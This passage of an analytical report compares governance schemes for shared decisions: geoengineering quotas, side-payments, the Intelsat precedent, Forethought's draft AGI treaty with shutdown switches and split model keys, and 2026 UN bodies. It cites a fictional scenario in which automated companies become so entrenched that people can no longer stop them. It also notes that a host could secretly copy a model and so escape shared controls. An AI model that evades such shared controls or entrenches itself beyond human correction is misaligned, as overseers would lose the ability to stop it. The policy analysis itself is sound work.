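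In one example with a strong incentive, four of five countries want little geoengineering and the fifth wants six times as much. For each country, a unit too much geoengineering does 5.5 times as much harm as a unit too little. Three of the four can form a stable agreement in which each cuts emissions three times as much as it would alone.

| | No agreement | Three countries agree |
|---|---|---|
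| Level of geoengineering | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Payoff to each member | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Payoff to the fourth country | −0.50 | 0.79 |
| Payoff to the free driver | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The members do better than before, but the fourth country, which doesn't join, gains three times as much as any of them. In another example, with milder harm and more evenly spread preferences, no agreement with more than two members is stable, and the level falls only from about 3.3 to 2.9 at best.

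This kind of treaty doesn't need the free driver's consent, and members only have to check each other's emissions, but the free driver can still do whatever it wants. The same idea applies on the Syr Darya, where electricity from Kazakhstan reduces Kyrgyzstan's need to release water in winter. On a shared platform, a government that wants very strict filters to prevent fraud might accept looser ones if police elsewhere caught more of the fraudsters.

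### A limited share for each state

*Distributed governance of Solar Radiation Management geoengineering* (Lockley, 2019) proposes letting states act alone within limits. States would first agree on the most geoengineering that anyone could reasonably want, probably enough to return to pre-industrial temperatures. Each state would then receive a share of that maximum, which Lockley prefers to base on past emissions. If the world had warmed by 2 °C and the United States had produced a quarter of all emissions, it could cool the planet by up to 0.5 °C without asking anyone.

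Suppose the five countries in the voting example set a maximum of 5, so that each may add at most 1. The countries that prefer 5 and 2 each add 1. The other three want no more than 1, so they add nothing, and the level is 2. The table compares this with other rules, using Weitzman's weights of 0.75 for each unit too much and 0.25 for each unit too little.

| Rule | Level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
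| No limit (free driver) | 5 | 12 |
| Equal shares of a maximum of 5 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Nobody acts | 0 | 2.25 |
| Vote with a 75 percent threshold | 1 | 2 |

Equal shares remove most of the harm from free-driving, but here they do worse than a moratorium. They produce the same level as a voting rule from Moulin's theorem about combining reports, which takes the median of the five preferred levels and the fixed numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, but no country has to report its preference. If the maximum total were 2.5 instead of 5, each country could add only 0.5 and the level would be 1, the best available. Countries would therefore argue about the maximum and how to divide it. Shares based on population would favour India and China, while shares based on past emissions would give the most control to the countries that caused the most warming.

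Lockley compares the system to a hot railway carriage in which passengers open the windows beside their own seats and rarely fight about it. The comparison rests on casual observation, as he acknowledges, and passengers have much less at stake than governments. He would allow states to leave their shares unused, pass them to others or perhaps sell them. To stop a few states from collecting most of the shares, he suggests capping pooled shares, for example at 25 percent of the total, but he expects side deals to make such limits hard to enforce. All geoengineering would have to be public, and Lockley leaves the problem of secret programmes to other work.

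A platform could give each government's AI agents a similar share of the changes or complaints it accepts. But the platform would have to know which agents belong to which government, since a government could otherwise evade its limit by using accounts that hide their owner.

### Paying for a different setting

In the five-country example, reducing the level from 5 to 1 lowers the total loss by 10, so the countries that benefit could pay the free driver, which prefers 5, at least 1 to accept the change. The country that prefers 2 could then raise the level to 2 by itself, so it would also need at least 0.25 to leave it at 1. The other three countries save 9 between them, which is more than enough to cover both payments.

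McEvoy and colleagues warn that an agreement based on such payments could unravel, because once one free driver accepts, the country with the next-highest preference takes its place. With many countries, many payments could be needed. Payments also give a country a reason to exaggerate how much it wants the action, or to build the means to carry it out. In the Bologna experiment on side-payments, students who could not talk to each other often paid the wrong team or offered too little.

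Side-payments address the disagreement itself, since the parties that gain compensate those that give way. Governments can negotiate these payments and make them in instalments. Lockley thinks governments would include them in their other dealings whatever the rules were, and suggests recording them publicly. Side-payments don't solve the commitment problem when one side has to act months before the other pays, as on the Syr Darya.

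### Keeping separate settings

If the parties can divide an outcome into domains, as they did with TikTok's algorithm and Mathbot's lists, they may have to agree only on the boundary between the domains and not on the outcome's level.

Separate settings are more valuable when the parties disagree more. In the clash model with preferred settings of 1 and −1, a shared setting of 0 gives each party a loss of 0.5, so separate settings are worth having if the loss from maintaining them is less than 0.5 per party. With preferred settings of 2 and −2, that threshold rises to 2.

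Separate settings can still affect each other. Suppose 10 percent of what each party experiences comes from the other's setting, and changing a setting carries no penalty. If the parties want to experience 1 and −1, they have to choose 1.25 and −1.25. If the share is 40 percent, they have to choose 5 and −5. As the share approaches one half, the required settings grow without limit, and the parties are in conflict again.

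X could more easily keep a separate advertising archive for Europe than separate rules for ranking replies in conversations that Europeans and Americans share. Regulators could also detect cheating more easily in the archive, because they can inspect it. Separate settings would not help people who disagree with their own government's choice.

### A satellite network as a model for AGI

Control of a single very powerful AI system is harder to divide. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, looks to the history of communications satellites for a way to share that control. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks.

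Intelsat was an international organisation that owned the first global satellite communications network. The United States had a large technical lead and could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

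Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the network, judged by telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent, which had to include some Europeans. If 60 days passed without agreement on matters such as budgets and launches, the support of another 8.5 percent was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

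Intelsat's members had one important shared setting to choose, the type of satellite. Engineers had made more progress on medium-altitude satellites, which suited the busy routes between Europe and the United States. Satellites that stay above one point on the Earth needed simpler ground stations and were better for poorer countries. The United States wanted this type, and Intelsat adopted it.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent and began to transfer management from an American company to Intelsat. They also added an assembly in which each country had one vote. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, remained small, but regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

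This history is good evidence that a dominant state will share control of a strategic technology when sharing serves its aims. It is weaker evidence that partners can restrain that state, because the United States got the satellite it wanted and most votes were unanimous. AGI would also have much greater military importance than communications satellites. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

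Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty, which it describes as a work in progress that is probably wrong in its details. The treaty would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

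| | Intelsat in 1964 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for votes | Expected use | Investment |
| US share | 60.1% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | Weighted majority | Weighted majority |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5% | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would include when to release a model and what values and goals to give it. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent of the shares between them, and 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would not get votes.

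That last rule could weaken the check on American power. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the other shares counted in a vote, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 68 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders consent, which appears in the proposal's summary but not in the draft treaty's voting rule.

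Members would need the project's permission to train any AI model with more than 10^27 calculations, and would have to accept inspections to check what such a model could do. Countries outside the project would have to respect the same limit to remain in good standing, and the project would cut off those that did not from AI-related trade. As a kind of side-payment, countries in good standing would get access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9 percent of the shares, mostly because of its population.

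The proposal mainly addresses the race, because members would stop training rival systems. It also gives them a procedure for handling disagreements over what the system should do. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement once one member gained a decisive advantage, so the commitment problem remains in the case where it matters most.

Forethought tentatively prefers this coalition to a project led by the United Nations, which it considers less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. It accepts that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It also suggests that some countries might use deterrence by sabotage to bring the United States into an agreement, threatening cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres if it tried to build AGI alone.

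### A joint laboratory or a halt

Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay according to national income, but each has one vote on its council. A laboratory with that rule would give the United States far less control than an organisation like Intelsat, and so less reason to join. Forethought also argues that CERN is a poor model because AGI will probably serve mainly commercial rather than scientific purposes.

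In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would ban advanced AI development everywhere outside the consortium. If the ban held, it would end the race, but the members would still have to decide what their laboratory should build. A state that suspected others of cheating would also have a strong reason to start a secret project.

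Halting development would at least postpone the choice of what to build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and under control, and strong public support for building it. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement for a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Members would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would check compliance by tracking AI chips and inspecting how they were used. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

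These proposals correspond to the moratorium in the clash model, which is a poor compromise when all the parties want some action. Whether states want action depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence would be. If they all expect a disaster, they lose little by waiting, but a state that expects a cure for cancer and a stronger army will want the halt to end early.

The two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's statement leave open who decides when they have been met. Scientists in different countries could disagree about safety, and strong public support in one country could coincide with fierce opposition in another. The parties would then still need a voting rule. Checking compliance would also become harder if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

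### Controls that several parties share

A vote has little effect on a state that has the machines on its own soil and decides to ignore the result. Negotiable controls are meant to help with this by having the parties bargain over who can direct, limit or stop a powerful system, after which engineers build the agreed terms into it. Critch and Russell describe a fictional case that shows why the parties should do this early. In it, automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, and people cannot agree on when and how far to slow them down. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and stopping them could mean years of hardship or a war.

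Forethought's proposal includes two controls of this kind. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder part of them. Unlocking a model would require two-thirds of the founders to agree, so with nine founders, any four could keep it locked.

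Weitzman's formula suggests that if nine founders have equal standing and the same losses, any one of them should be able to use the switch only if running the system by mistake is at least eight times as harmful as stopping it by mistake. That may be true of a system that could kill many people, but not of one that schedules water.

These controls would make it harder for the host country to seize the project, but only if the host hasn't secretly copied a complete model. They could also cause new disputes. For instance, a founder that disliked a decision could threaten to shut everything down unless the others gave way.

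For ordinary AI agents, the parties may be able to rely on shared rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, distinguishes three situations:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls all the agents and can change any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. None of them can correct a problem alone, and their different interests can cause new failures.
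- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, so most controls depend on common standards and collective action.

Two governments whose agents meet without agreed rules are in something close to an open environment. If they agreed on how the agents identify themselves and when the agents must stop and ask a person, they would move towards federated governance. Shared procedures like these prevented many failures in the tests of AI assistants and clinic agents. The framework's focus on who can act also helps find gaps, such as a harm that no participating organisation can stop alone.

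The Australian report makes no policy recommendations and sets aside failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Those failures matter most in a dispute between governments. Good rules could stop two agents from fighting by accident, but governments would still need a reason not to have their agents break them.

### What international bodies can decide in 2026

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, and its chairs summarise the discussion. Its first sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can order a government or company to change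 a system.

The panel could still help two governments settle disagreements about facts, such as what a system can do, if both accept its account. But even without any power, the panel met resistance when the General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised development, common standards and access to AI for poorer countries. It included no rule for settling disputes between members and no way to enforce decisions. The organisation could help members agree on technical standards, but China's rivals may hesitate to accept them from a body based in Shanghai.

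Talks on military AI have a narrower subject and could in principle lead to binding law. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, with a mandate to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but these are not binding. In December 2024 it passed one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against.

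A separate series of summits on the responsible use of military AI has produced only voluntary declarations. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. Declarations like this may establish norms among the states that sign, but they don't restrain the two countries with the most advanced AI.

The United States objects partly on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A country that leads in a technology also has the most to lose from a rule that gives others a say. The history of Intelsat suggests that such a country may share control if it keeps a majority of the votes and gets something it wants in return. These terms make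 an agreement more likely but restrain the leading country less.

States outside these arrangements have the opposite complaint. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven major international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none of them. Forethought admits that its list of founding members is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

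The United States kept developing countries out of the first Intelsat negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. The founders had promised from the start to negotiate new agreements, and those agreements, reached in 1973, gave developing countries more influence. Forethought's draft treaty makes a similar promise, but the new terms might not come until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner. By then, its founders could already have chosen the AI system's values and decided who may use it.
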